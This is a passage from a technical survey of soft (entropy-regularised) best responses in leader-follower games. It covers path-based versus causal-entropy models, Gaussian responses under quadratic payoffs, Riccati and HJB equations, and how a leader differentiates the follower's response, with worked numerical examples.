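Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2012), in *Recursive Stochastic Choice*, characterise two choice rules that both reduce to the logit formula when there is only one decision. One is the discounted logit of applied work, which corresponds to the soft Bellman equations and always favours larger menus. The other penalises adding undesirable options. Their later paper, *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (2015), covers a range of attitudes to choice with a single parameter. A choice-averse person prefers to drop an item from a menu if its value is below some threshold, and more choice-averse people have a stronger preference for postponing decisions.

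Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2016), in *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, find that if acquiring information reduces a person's payoff, their choices over time follow a rule like dynamic logit, but biased towards a default that doesn't depend on the actual circumstances. They show that this model and dynamic logit fit a given set of choices equally well but make different predictions when the situation changes, as it does when a leader changes its policy.

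A leader can test whether extra options attract the follower by adding worthless actions to G. With $\theta = 0.8$ and ten worthless actions instead of one, a follower with real shocks should venture more often (78% of the time instead of 67%), while one that expects its own mistakes should venture less often (42% instead of 60%). A leader that trusts the soft value might add useless options to attract the follower, and drive it away if it expects its own mistakes.

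If the test shows no liking for extra options, a reference policy provides a repair that keeps the rest of the method. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) gives the corresponding recursion, in which the soft value becomes

$$V(s) = \tau\log\sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\exp(Q(s,b)/\tau).$$

When $\rho$ is uniform, this subtracts $\tau\log n$ in every state and gives the last row of the table. The probabilities $\rho$ sum to one, so this soft value is a kind of average and can't exceed the best action value. Soft value iteration still converges, by the same proof.

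### Whole paths, and why the follower can't choose its luck

When every transition is certain and $\gamma = 1$, the step-by-step response has a simple description in terms of whole paths. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each of which is $\exp((Q_h - V_h)/\tau)$. With certain transitions, $Q_h$ is the reward at step $h$ plus $V_{h+1}$. In the product, each $V_{h+1}$ therefore cancels against the same term at the next step, leaving

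$$\Pr(\text{path}) = \exp\Big(\frac{R(\text{path}) - V_1(s_1)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $R$ is the total reward along the path. The follower behaves as if it made a single Gibbs choice among all possible paths.

If the gate is always open, for example, the follower has three paths, with returns of 0.5, 1 and 0. At $\tau = 0.5$ their weights are $e^1$, $e^2$ and $e^0$, and dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The last two paths go through G, and their probabilities add up to the 0.755 in the earlier table. Venturing accounts for two of the three paths, which also shows the follower's preference for having options.

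The exact formula does not hold when rewards are discounted. Gleave and Toyer keep a version of it by raising the probability of each later action to a power of $\gamma$, but the resulting values no longer sum to one.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a path model of this kind to study drivers' routes. It suits that problem well, because a driver who turns left nearly always ends up on the road to the left. With random transitions, the obvious extension is to multiply each path's weight by the probability of the luck it requires:

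$$\widehat{\Pr}(\text{path}) \propto \Big[\prod_h P^\mu(s_{h+1} \mid s_h,b_h)\Big]\exp\big(R(\text{path})/\tau\big).$$

This gives the wrong answer. At $\theta = 0.2$, the safe path has weight $e^1 = 2.718$, the two paths through G have total weight $0.2 \times (e^2 + 1) = 1.678$, and the path that finds the gate closed has weight 0.8. The formula therefore predicts that the follower will venture with probability 0.48, whereas the soft Bellman equations give 0.36. It also implies that a follower that ventures will find the gate open 68% of the time, although the leader opens it only 20% of the time. The formula gives probability 0.28 to the path that ends with the good action in G, but even a follower that always ventured and always chose the good action would take that path with probability only 0.20.

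Levine traces the error to the recursion that the path formula implies, in which the action value is

$$Q(s,b) = r^\mu(s,b) + \tau\log\sum_{s'}P^\mu(s' \mid s,b)\exp(V(s')/\tau)$$

instead of the reward plus an expected value. The second term has the same form as the soft value for a follower with a reference policy, with $P^\mu$ as the reference and next states in place of actions. In effect, the formula assumes that the follower picks its next state as well as its action, and pays only $\tau$ times a KL divergence for departing from the true odds.

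The path formula can predict reckless behaviour. Gleave and Toyer describe a choice between a sure route to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise loses 100. The shortcut's expected payoff is −49.5. At $\tau = 1$ and without discounting, the path formula values it at about 0.31, because it treats the bad outcome as avoidable for a penalty of only $\log 2$, or 0.69. It predicts that the follower takes the shortcut a third of the time, and this would hardly change if the loss were a million. Under the soft Bellman equations, the probability of taking the shortcut is about $10^{-22}$.

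This problem arises in leader-follower games even when the physical world is deterministic, because a mixed commitment generally makes the induced transitions random. In the gate example, the only randomness is the leader's own draw. A leader that used the path formula would be assuming that the follower could influence which action the leader draws.

Maximising the entropy of whole paths while holding the true transition probabilities fixed doesn't solve the problem either. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy is the sum of the entropy of the follower's actions and the entropy of the transitions. The second term rewards the follower for choosing actions with unpredictable outcomes. At $\theta = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.5$, it adds 0.25 to the value of venturing, more than doubling that value.

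Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the unwanted part by counting only the uncertainty of each action given what the follower knows when it acts:

$$H(b_{1:H} \,\|\, s_{1:H}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\nu_h(b_h \mid s_h)\Big].$$

They call this the causal entropy. Ordinary conditional entropy would also condition on later states. If the follower reached G, it must have ventured, so conditional entropy would count that choice as certain even though the follower might have played safe. Causal entropy leaves out later states because they can't influence earlier actions.

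The expected sum of entropies in the follower's objective is the causal entropy when $\gamma = 1$ and a discounted version of it otherwise. The soft Bellman equations maximise this objective while keeping the transition probabilities at their true values. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal and path-based models coincide when transitions are deterministic. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) points out that when transitions are random, the best distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the true dynamics, in which case no policy produces it.

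Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also give a reason to use the soft response as a forecast without assuming that the follower values entropy. Suppose the leader knows the transition probabilities and the averages of certain features of the follower's behaviour, such as how often it reaches G. Many follower policies may match those averages. The one with the highest causal entropy minimises the worst-case log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens. This guarantee covers the follower's behaviour under the leader policy that produced the averages. If the leader changes its policy, the averages will usually change, and predicting the new ones requires an assumption about what the follower is trying to achieve.

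## Computing the response when actions are continuous

A follower that sets a price, a steering angle or a heating level chooses from a continuum, so its policy is a probability density. Entropy behaves differently for densities than for discrete distributions, and sometimes no best response exists. When one does, it is still a Gibbs policy. If payoffs are quadratic, the response is a Gaussian distribution with simple formulas for its mean and variance.

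### From sums to integrals

Let $q(b)$ again be the follower's induced payoff from action $b$. The follower now chooses a density $\nu$ to maximise

$$\int \nu(b)\,q(b)\,db + \tau H(\nu), \qquad H(\nu) = -\int \nu(b)\log\nu(b)\,db,$$

where $H$ is the differential entropy. The KL argument from the one-shot game works with integrals in place of sums, and gives the unique best response

$$\nu^*(b) = \frac{\exp(q(b)/\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(q(b)/\tau)\,db,$$

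as long as $Z$ is finite. That holds for any bounded payoff on a bounded interval. On the whole real line, the payoff must fall fast enough as actions become extreme. A follower that is indifferent among all real numbers can spread its policy over ever wider intervals, which raises its entropy without limit, so it has no best response. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out by subtracting a quadratic penalty for large actions from a bounded reward.

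Whether the response exists can also depend on the temperature. If $q(b) = -\log(1+b^2)$, then $Z$ is finite only for $\tau$ below 2. At $\tau = 1$ the response is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. If the leader's payoff is proportional to $b$, its expected value is then undefined, even though the follower's response exists.

### Negative entropy and units of measurement

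A uniform density on an interval of width $w$ has differential entropy $\log w$, which is negative if $w$ is less than 1. As the interval shrinks to a single action, the entropy falls to minus infinity, whereas choosing one of finitely many actions with certainty has entropy zero. The follower's soft value may therefore be lower than its highest payoff, because playing the best action with certainty incurs an infinite entropy penalty.

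Differential entropy also depends on how we measure the action. Suppose a driver is indifferent among all speeds from 50 to 100 km/h on a 100 km trip. If the action is the speed, the Gibbs response is uniform over speeds, and the driver exceeds 75 km/h half the time. If the action is the journey time, the response is uniform between one and two hours, and the driver exceeds 75 km/h a third of the time.

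Switching from metres to centimetres is less harmful, because it adds the same constant, $\tau\log 100$, to the objective for every policy, so the response in a one-shot game stays the same. But the constant matters if an earlier choice determines whether the follower reaches the continuous decision. Suppose that at $\tau = 0.5$ a follower can take a payoff of 1, or enter a state where it picks any point on a one-metre line for a payoff of 0. The soft value of that state is 0 in metres and 2.30 in centimetres, so the predicted probability of entering rises from 0.12 to 0.93.

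Penalising the KL divergence from a reference policy solves both problems, because this divergence is the same in any units. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) uses this penalty to guarantee an optimal policy for very general action sets with bounded costs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a unique Gibbs density by measuring entropy relative to a finite reference measure. The analyst still has to choose the reference, but the choice is explicit rather than implied by the units.

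### A quadratic payoff

Suppose a system is at a distance $x$ from its target. The leader pushes it by $l$ and the follower by $b$, and the follower's payoff is

$$-\big(k(x+l+b)^2 + c\,b^2\big),$$

with $k$ and $c$ positive. The first term penalises the remaining distance, and the second penalises the follower's effort. Completing the square gives

$$q(b) = -(k+c)\Big(b + \frac{k(x+l)}{k+c}\Big)^2 - \frac{kc}{k+c}(x+l)^2.$$

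The last term doesn't involve $b$, so it cancels from the Gibbs density. What remains is the exponential of a negative square, so the response is Gaussian:

$$\nu^* = \mathcal{N}\Big(-\frac{k(x+l)}{k+c},\; \frac{\tau}{2(k+c)}\Big).$$

With $k = c = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $x + l = 2$, the follower's action has mean −1 and variance 0.125. A perfectly rational follower would play exactly −1 and get −2. The noisy follower gets −2.25 on average, and its soft value is −2.06, which shows that the soft value can be below the best available payoff. The expected loss of 0.25 is $\tau/2$ for any $k$ and $c$, because a follower with a flatter payoff makes larger errors, but an error of a given size reduces its payoff proportionally less.

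Each unit of the leader's push shifts the mean of the follower's action by $-k/(k+c)$ and leaves the variance unchanged. To make the follower more predictable, the leader has to change the curvature of the follower's payoff. Penalising the follower's effort, so that $c$ rises from 1 to 3, halves the variance to 0.0625 but also halves the mean response to −0.5.

If the leader randomises its push and the follower sees only the policy, the follower's response depends only on the average push. The leader's variance $s^2$ lowers the follower's expected payoff by $ks^2$ whatever the follower does, so it doesn't affect the response. If the follower sees the push itself, its average action over all pushes is the same, but its mean action for a given push varies with that push, which adds $(k/(k+c))^2s^2$ to the overall variance of its action.

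### Many steps and the Riccati equation

Now let the position after both pushes, $x + l + b$, become the next state. The soft Bellman equations still apply, with an integral in the soft value. Suppose the follower's soft value at the next step is $-P$ times the squared state, plus a constant. Then its action value today is

$$-(k+\gamma P)(x+l+b)^2 - c\,b^2 + \text{constant}.$$

This is the one-step problem with $k$ replaced by $K = k + \gamma P$, so the response is Gaussian with mean $-K(x+l)/(K+c)$ and variance $\tau/(2(K+c))$. Zero-mean noise in the state's movement changes only the constant.

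Suppose the leader follows a feedback rule $l = \theta x$, pushing in proportion to the current distance. Substituting it into the maximised payoff gives today's curvature in terms of tomorrow's:

$$P_{\text{today}} = \frac{cK}{K+c}(1+\theta)^2, \qquad K = k + \gamma P_{\text{tomorrow}}.$$

This is a Riccati equation. If the game has a final step, we set $P = 0$ after that step and work backwards. Otherwise, we repeat the calculation until $P$ converges. The table gives the results for $k = c = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ with no final step.

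| Leader's rule $\theta$ | Curvature $P$ | Mean response at $x = 2$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 | 0.132 | −0.528 | 0.118 |
| 0 | 0.607 | −1.215 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 1.595 | −2.127 | 0.073 |

A leader that pulls the system towards the target reduces the follower's loss from errors, because the leader will correct part of them later. The follower then corrects errors less strongly, and its actions vary more. A leader that amplifies errors has the opposite effect. If the leader announces a schedule of pushes in advance and doesn't respond to the state, the follower's mean action shifts but $P$ and the variance stay the same.

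Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, give the version for vectors. If the next state is $Ax + Bb$ plus noise and the payoff is $-(x^\top M x + b^\top C b)$, the covariance of the response is

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\big(C + \gamma B^\top P B\big)^{-1}.$$

They prove that this policy is optimal among all policies that satisfy some regularity conditions, not just Gaussian ones, and the result doesn't require the system noise to be Gaussian. The temperature doesn't appear in the Riccati equation, so the policy's mean action is what a perfectly rational follower would play. *Maximum entropy optimal density control of discrete-time linear systems and Schrödinger bridges* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for a fixed number of steps, where the policy is the usual controller plus independent Gaussian noise.

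The leader's problem is harder. *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Lü, Ma and Wang, 2026) studies a continuous-time game without entropy in which the leader's feedback rule likewise enters the follower's Riccati equation. The equation's solution depends nonlinearly on that rule, so the leader's problem is no longer linear-quadratic, even though the system is linear and both players have quadratic costs.

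Lü and colleagues also stress that the leader may later want to break its commitment. In the example above, the leader's rule for tomorrow affects how the follower behaves today. Once today is over, the leader no longer has that reason to keep the rule and may prefer another. They therefore look for a rule that the leader never wants to revise, and show that it gives a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium, in which neither player wants to change its strategy from any time and state onwards. A leader that can commit for the whole game doesn't need this restriction.

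### Continuous time

In continuous time, the state follows

$$dx = f(x,a,b)\,dt + \sigma(x,a,b)\,dW,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion, $f$ is the drift and $\sigma$ is the volatility. A relaxed control assigns a density over actions to each moment, instead of a single action. Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, work out its effect by imagining many copies of the system, each with its own randomly drawn action. By the law of large numbers, the average movement of the copies depends on the average of $f$, and their spread on the average of $\sigma^2$. If the volatility is $Db$, for example, a policy with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ produces an average squared volatility of $D^2(m^2+s^2)$, so randomising makes the state more volatile.

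To find the follower's response, we consider a short time step of length $dt$. The payoff and the entropy weight are both proportional to $dt$, so their ratio stays finite as the step shrinks. If the entropy weight per step were fixed instead, the follower would become more random as the steps got shorter.

Let $\kappa$ be the discount rate, and let the superscript $\mu$ denote an average over the leader's policy. The follower's value $V$ satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation

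$$\kappa V(x) = \max_\nu \left\{\int \nu(b)\,q_x(b)\,db + \tau H(\nu)\right\},$$
$$q_x(b) = r^\mu(x,b) + f^\mu(x,b)V'(x) + \tfrac12(\sigma^2)^\mu(x,b)V''(x).$$

For a given state, the right-hand side is the one-shot problem again. The maximiser is the Gibbs density proportional to $\exp(q_x(b)/\tau)$, and substituting it gives

$$\kappa V(x) = \tau\log\int\exp(q_x(b)/\tau)\,db.$$

As *Exploratory HJB equations and their convergence* (2021) points out, this equation no longer contains a maximum over actions. It is still a nonlinear differential equation for $V$ and rarely has an explicit solution. For systems without random noise, *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Maximum Entropy Optimal Control* (Kim, 2020) proves that the follower's value is the equation's unique viscosity solution, a type of solution that allows kinks in $V$.

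Wang and colleagues solve the linear-quadratic case. If the payoff contains $-cb^2$ and the follower's action adds $Db$ to the volatility, the response is Gaussian with variance

$$\frac{\tau}{2c - D^2V''}.$$

Here $V''$ is negative, so the variance is smaller when actions have a larger effect on volatility. Wang and colleagues model an agent that randomises in order to learn, and they conclude that a noisier environment reduces the need to explore. For a follower that randomises only because it is imprecise, a natural reading is that errors which add volatility reduce its payoff more.

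If $D = 0$, the variance is $\tau/(2c)$, which does not depend on the leader's feedback rule. This differs from the discrete-time result because an error in $b$ over a very short step barely moves the state, so its future cost is negligible compared with its immediate cost. The leader can still influence the mean through $V'$.

The mean again equals the rational response, and the temperature only adds a constant to $V$. Randomising reduces the follower's total payoff by $\tau/(2\kappa)$, the one-shot loss of $\tau/2$ incurred continuously and discounted.

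### A game with switching regimes

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Linear-Quadratic Stackelberg Differential Games*, apply this approach to a game whose conditions change abruptly, as in an economy that moves between boom and recession. A Markov chain picks the current regime, and each regime has its own dynamics and payoffs. Drift and volatility are linear in the state and in both players' actions. Both players value entropy, with temperatures $\tau_L$ for the leader and $\tau$ for the follower. The follower's payoff per unit of time, rewritten from a cost, is

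$$-\big(x^\top M x + (b+\omega a)^\top R\,(b+\omega a)\big),$$

so apart from its effect on the state, the follower wants to offset a fraction $\omega$ of the leader's action. The leader's payoff has the same form with the roles reversed.

Switching adds a term to the HJB equation for the chance of moving to another regime. This term doesn't involve $b$, so it affects the response only through $V$. With a one-dimensional state and actions, and $\bar a$ for the leader's mean action, the follower's response in each regime is Gaussian with

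$$\text{mean} = \frac{BV' + DV''(Cx + D_L\bar a) - 2\omega R\,\bar a}{2R - D^2V''}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tau}{2R - D^2V''}.$$

Here $B$ is the effect of the follower's action on the drift, and $C$, $D_L$ and $D$ are the effects of the state, the leader's action and the follower's action, respectively, on the volatility. All four can differ between regimes.

The leader's equilibrium policy is also Gaussian, with variance $\tau_L/(2R_L - D_L^2V_L'')$, where $R_L$ and $V_L$ are the leader's payoff weight and value. The follower's reaction affects the leader's mean but does not appear in the variance formula, because the follower responds to the leader's average action and can't react to individual draws.

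Hu and colleagues suggest that players with less influence over the system act more randomly. The formulas only partly support this. The variance of a player's actions depends on $R$, which measures how much the player dislikes missing its preferred action, and on the player's influence over volatility, but not on $B$, its influence over the drift.

A further difficulty is that Hu and colleagues derive the leader's policy by dynamic programming, taking the follower's value function as given at each moment. A leader that commits for the whole game would also want to shape that function, for the reasons Lü and colleagues give. Hu and colleagues' result is therefore best read as a feedback equilibrium, although they present it as optimal commitment.

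Hu and colleagues' main simulation has two regimes and a two-dimensional state, with $\tau_L = 3$ and $\tau = 4$. The algorithm approximates each player's value in each regime by a quadratic function and alternates between updating values and policies. It converged after 81 iterations. The follower's payoff weight $R$ is 8 in the first regime and 7 in the second, so the variance of its action would be 0.25 and 0.286 respectively if actions didn't affect volatility. Because they do, the variances are smaller. When Hu and colleagues raised both temperatures from 1 to 4 and then to 6, the mean actions barely changed and the variances rose, as the formulas predict.

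The players' costs, net of the entropy reward, also fell as the temperatures rose. The extra randomness raises their actual costs, but the entropy reward more than offsets the increase. Hu and colleagues take the fall as evidence that exploration finds better policies, but in this model the temperatures change only the constant in each player's value and leave the mean actions unchanged.

They also argue that entropy helps the algorithm escape poor solutions. In a one-dimensional example, the equations for the game without entropy have two positive solutions, and their algorithm, run at a temperature of 0.01, finds the one with lower costs for both players. But adding entropy doesn't change these equations, so the regularised game has the same two solutions. The starting point or the updating procedure could explain why the algorithm finds the better one, but they don't run it without entropy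 to check.

The numbers in this example were also computed with a misprint in the leader's policy, where one term uses the leader's effect on the drift instead of the follower's. Correcting it still gives two solutions, but the cost coefficients of the leader and follower change from (0.114, 0.048) to (0.113, 0.043) in the better solution, and from (0.172, 1.628) to (0.184, 1.951) in the worse one.

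### Without quadratic payoffs

The Gibbs density and the entropy-regularised HJB equation don't require quadratic payoffs, but the Gaussian response does. In discrete time, the next step's value must also be quadratic, because $V(x+l+b)$ appears in the exponent. In continuous time it need not be, because the exponent contains only $V'$ and $V''$ at the current state. Wang and colleagues note that the response is still Gaussian if the payoff is quadratic in $b$ and the drift and volatility are linear in $b$, however they depend on $x$. The mean may then be nonlinear in the state, and the variance may also vary with the state. The Riccati equation, and the temperature-independent mean that comes with it, require the full linear-quadratic structure.

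Limits on the follower's actions break that structure. If the follower in the one-step example can't go below −1, its response is the upper half of the Gaussian, with mean −0.72 at $\tau = 0.5$ and −0.91 at $\tau = 0.05$. A leader that ignored the limit would predict a mean of −1 at both temperatures.

The error is worse when the payoff has two peaks. For example, if a driver can pass an obstacle on either side, the response distribution also has two peaks, and a Gaussian centred between them would predict a collision.

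In such cases we can compute the response numerically. *Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations via policy iterations* (2025) treats problems with a bounded action set by policy iteration, which computes the value of the current policy, replaces the policy with the Gibbs density for that value, and repeats. Another option is to draw samples from the Gibbs density without computing $Z$. The method that Zhu and colleagues analyse for general payoffs moves each sampled action uphill and adds noise:

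$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \eta\, q'(b) + \sqrt{2\tau\eta}\;\xi,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is a standard normal draw. In the one-step example, the samples settle at a variance of $1/(8-16\eta)$. That is 0.139 at $\eta = 0.05$, and it approaches the correct 0.125 as the step shrinks.

When the follower's policy has two peaks and the temperature is low, a sample rarely crosses the valley between them, so the method can take a very long time to sample each peak in the right proportion. The general convergence guarantees weaken exponentially in $1/\tau$ as the temperature falls. Zhu and colleagues prove that the linear-quadratic case avoids this slowdown. A leader optimising its own policy against such a follower has to repeat this sampling many times, which makes methods that learn from ordinary interaction data attractive. Kudo and colleagues test one such method on continuous-state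 tasks.

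## Differentiating the response with respect to the leader's policy

Because the Gibbs policy has an explicit formula, the leader can differentiate it to find how the follower's response changes with the leader's policy. The leader can use this to improve its policy, which it couldn't do by solving the follower's problem only once. It could also change one parameter slightly, solve the follower's problem again and compare the results, but with a hundred parameters it would have to do this a hundred times for every adjustment.

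### How each probability responds

Let $d$ denote the derivative with respect to one of the leader's parameters $\theta$. The one-shot response satisfies $\log\nu(b) = (q(b) - v)/\tau$, where $v = \tau\log\sum_b\exp(q(b)/\tau)$ is the soft value. Differentiating $v$ gives

$$dv = \sum_{b'}\nu(b')\,dq(b'),$$

the average change in the follower's payoffs under its current policy. The follower's own adjustment doesn't appear, because at an optimum a small change of policy has no first-order effect on its objective. Since $d\nu(b) = \nu(b)\,d\log\nu(b)$,

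$$d\nu(b) = \frac{\nu(b)}{\tau}\Big[dq(b) - \sum_{b'}\nu(b')\,dq(b')\Big].$$

An action becomes more likely if its payoff rises by more than the average. In the running game with $\theta = p$, the payoff from L rises by 1 per unit of $p$ and the payoff from R falls by 1, so the formula reduces to $d\nu(R) = -2\nu(L)\nu(R)/\tau$.

| $\tau$ | $\nu(R)$ at $p = 0.4$ | $d\nu(R)/dp$ at $p = 0.4$ | $d\nu(R)/dp$ at $p = 0.5$ |
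|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | −0.50 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | −0.96 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.731 | −1.97 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.881 | −2.10 | −5 |
| 0.05 | 0.982 | −0.71 | −10 |
| 0.02 | 1.000 | −0.005 | −25 |

At the tie, the response gets steeper without limit as the temperature falls. Away from the tie, it gets steeper and then flattens, because a follower that almost always chooses one action has little probability left to shift. If one action has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the absolute changes in the probabilities sum to at most $2\varepsilon/\tau$ times the gap between the largest and smallest $dq(b)$. When one action is strictly best, $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially in $1/\tau$, so this bound tends to zero despite the division by $\tau$.

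### A limit on the size of the response

The total absolute change in the follower's policy is

$$\sum_b|d\nu(b)| = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_b\nu(b)\,\Big|dq(b) - \sum_{b'}\nu(b')\,dq(b')\Big|.$$

The sum on the right is the mean absolute deviation of $dq$. It can't exceed the standard deviation, which in turn can't exceed half the gap between the largest and smallest $dq(b)$, and that is at most $\max_b|dq(b)|$. For a larger change, we can move the payoffs in a straight line from $q$ to $q'$ and add up the small changes along the way:

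$$\sum_b|\nu'(b) - \nu(b)| \le \frac{\max_b|q'(b) - q(b)|}{\tau}.$$

A function with such a bound is called Lipschitz. When $p$ goes from 0.49 to 0.51 in the running game, each payoff changes by 0.02, so at $\tau = 0.2$ the bound is 0.1. The total change in the follower's action probabilities is 0.0999.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves a related bound that uses the same norm to measure changes in payoffs and probabilities. For example, no single probability can change by more than $1/(2\tau)$ times the largest change in a payoff. Many earlier papers assumed a constant twice as large, and Nair shows that $1/(2\tau)$ can't be improved.

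Hebbar and Langbort (2024), in *Responding to Promises*, state a bound directly in terms of the leader's policy. This bound is looser, allowing a total change of 0.2 in the example above, but it is enough for their purpose. In their game, the leader faces a series of followers of unknown types, who respond to a weighted average of its recent commitments instead of the latest one. Because the responses are smooth, the leader can learn to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy. If followers remember $B$ rounds, the leader's total shortfall against that policy after $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt{BT}$.

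Smoothness also limits how much the leader loses from its own errors. In the running game, the leader's payoff is $1 + p + 2\nu(R)$, so an error of 0.02 in $p$ lowers the payoff by at most $0.02(1 + 1/\tau)$, or 0.12 at $\tau = 0.2$. Against an exact best responder, the same error could lower it by almost 2.

### The leader's full gradient

The leader's expected payoff is $\sum_b\nu(b)\,u^\mu(b)$, where $u^\mu(b) = \sum_a\mu(a)\,u(a,b)$ is what it expects if the follower plays $b$. A change in $\theta$ affects this payoff directly through $\mu$ and indirectly through $\nu$. Substituting the formula for $d\nu$ into the indirect part turns it into a covariance:

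$$dU = \underbrace{\sum_b\nu(b)\sum_a d\mu(a)\,u(a,b)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{b\sim\nu}\big(u^\mu(b),\,dq(b)\big)}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

This full derivative is the hypergradient. The covariance is positive if the change in $\theta$ makes the leader's preferred follower actions more attractive to the follower.

At $p = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the direct term is +1, because the leader's payoff from T is 1 higher than from B whatever the follower does. The leader's expected payoff is 1.4 if the follower plays L and 3.4 if it plays R, but raising $p$ makes L more attractive to the follower and R less so. The covariance is therefore $0.119 \times 0.881 \times (1.4 - 3.4) \times (1 - (-1)) = -0.42$, and dividing by $\tau$ gives −4.2. The full gradient is −3.2.

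The leader's payoff is 3.191 at $p = 0.39$, 3.162 at 0.4 and 3.126 at 0.41, which confirms that the derivative is negative at $p = 0.4$. A leader that ignored the follower's response would use only the direct term and raise $p$, which would lower its payoff.

The hypergradient describes how the leader's objective changes only near the current policy. At $\tau = 0.02$ it is +0.99 at $p = 0.4$, which barely reflects the sharp drop at $p = 1/2$, so safe step sizes shrink as the temperature falls. Finding the leader's best policy overall is a separate problem.

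If the follower sees the leader's action before choosing, $dq$ is zero and the indirect term disappears from the one-shot game.

The covariance formula also holds for continuous actions. In the quadratic example, where the leader pushes by $l$ and the follower by $b$, $dq(b)/dl = -2k(x+l+b)$. The derivative of the follower's mean action is therefore $-2k\,\mathrm{Var}(b)/\tau$. Since $\mathrm{Var}(b) = \tau/(2(k+c))$, the temperature cancels and leaves $-k/(k+c)$, the slope found earlier by completing the square.

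### A follower that plans ahead

For a planning follower, the soft Bellman equations give $\nu(b \mid s) = \exp(A(s,b)/\tau)$, where $A = Q - V$ is the advantage of an action over the soft value of the state. Hence

$$d\nu(b \mid s) = \frac{\nu(b \mid s)}{\tau}\,dA(s,b), \qquad dA(s,b) = dQ(s,b) - \sum_{b'}\nu(b' \mid s)\,dQ(s,b').$$

This is the one-shot formula with $Q$ in place of $q$. The extra work is in finding $dQ$, because a change in the leader's policy alters the follower's rewards and transitions now and in every later state. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation gives

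$$dQ(s,b) = dr^\mu(s,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\Big[dP^\mu(s' \mid s,b)\,V(s') + P^\mu(s' \mid s,b)\sum_{b'}\nu(b' \mid s')\,dQ(s',b')\Big].$$

Once we have $V$ and $\nu$, this equation is linear in $dQ$. It has the same form as the equation for the value of a fixed policy, with $dr^\mu + \gamma\sum_{s'}dP^\mu V$ as the reward, so repeated substitution converges by a factor of $\gamma$ per pass. Thoma and colleagues write the solution as an average over the follower's future path:

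$$dQ(s,b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\Big(dr^\mu(s_t,b_t) + \gamma\,V(s_{t+1})\,d\log P^\mu(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,b_t)\Big)\,\Big|\,s_0 = s,\,b_0 = b\Big].$$

The logarithm comes from the identity $dP = P\,d\log P$, which turns a sum over possible next states into an average over the states actually reached. A leader can estimate that average from observed paths.

In the gate example with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, opening the gate more often raises the value of venturing at a rate of $V(G) = 1.063$ and leaves the value of playing safe unchanged. At $\theta = 0.5$ the follower's probability of venturing therefore rises at a rate of $0.516 \times 0.484 \times 1.063/0.5 = 0.53$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the rate is 0.25.

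The leader's hypergradient adds up the covariances along the path. Let $Q_L(s,b)$ be the leader's expected discounted payoff after the follower plays $b$ in $s$, without any entropy reward, and let $\gamma_L$ be its discount factor. Then

$$dJ_L = \text{direct term} + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma_L^t\,\mathrm{Cov}_b\big(Q_L(s_t,b),\,dQ(s_t,b)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the leader gets 1 whenever the follower reaches G. At $\theta = 0.5$, the follower ventures with probability 0.52, so raising $\theta$ directly increases the leader's payoff at a rate of 0.52. The covariance term adds 0.27 to this rate, because the follower ventures more often when the gate is more reliable.

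The direct term depends on how the leader influences the game. If it sets rewards and transitions as a designer, the direct term contains the change in its own reward and the effect of the new transitions on where the follower goes. If it acts alongside the follower, as in a Markov game, the direct term is the ordinary policy gradient, the average of $Q_L(s,a,b)\,d\log\mu(a \mid s)$. Kudo and colleagues derive the hypergradient for such a game with a follower that sees the leader's current action. In that case

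$$dQ(s,a,b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^\infty\gamma^t\,V(s_t,a_t)\,d\log\mu(a_t \mid s_t)\,\Big|\,s,a,b\Big].$$

The sum starts at the next step because the follower already knows the current action. Their version also includes the current step, but that term is the same for every $b$, so it drops out of the covariance. The indirect term that vanished in the one-shot game reappears here because the leader can still influence the follower's present choice through what it commits to do later.

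If the follower doesn't see the leader's action, the sum starts at the current step, and each term is $\gamma^t\,d\log\mu(a_t \mid s_t)\,[r(s_t,a_t,b_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})]$. With a single step, the sum reduces to the one-shot $dq(b)$.

### The implicit function theorem as an alternative

A more general method doesn't need a formula for the response. Suppose the follower's policy has parameters $x$, chosen to maximise $J_F(\theta,x)$. At the optimum $\partial J_F/\partial x = 0$, and this must remain true as $\theta$ changes. Differentiating the condition gives

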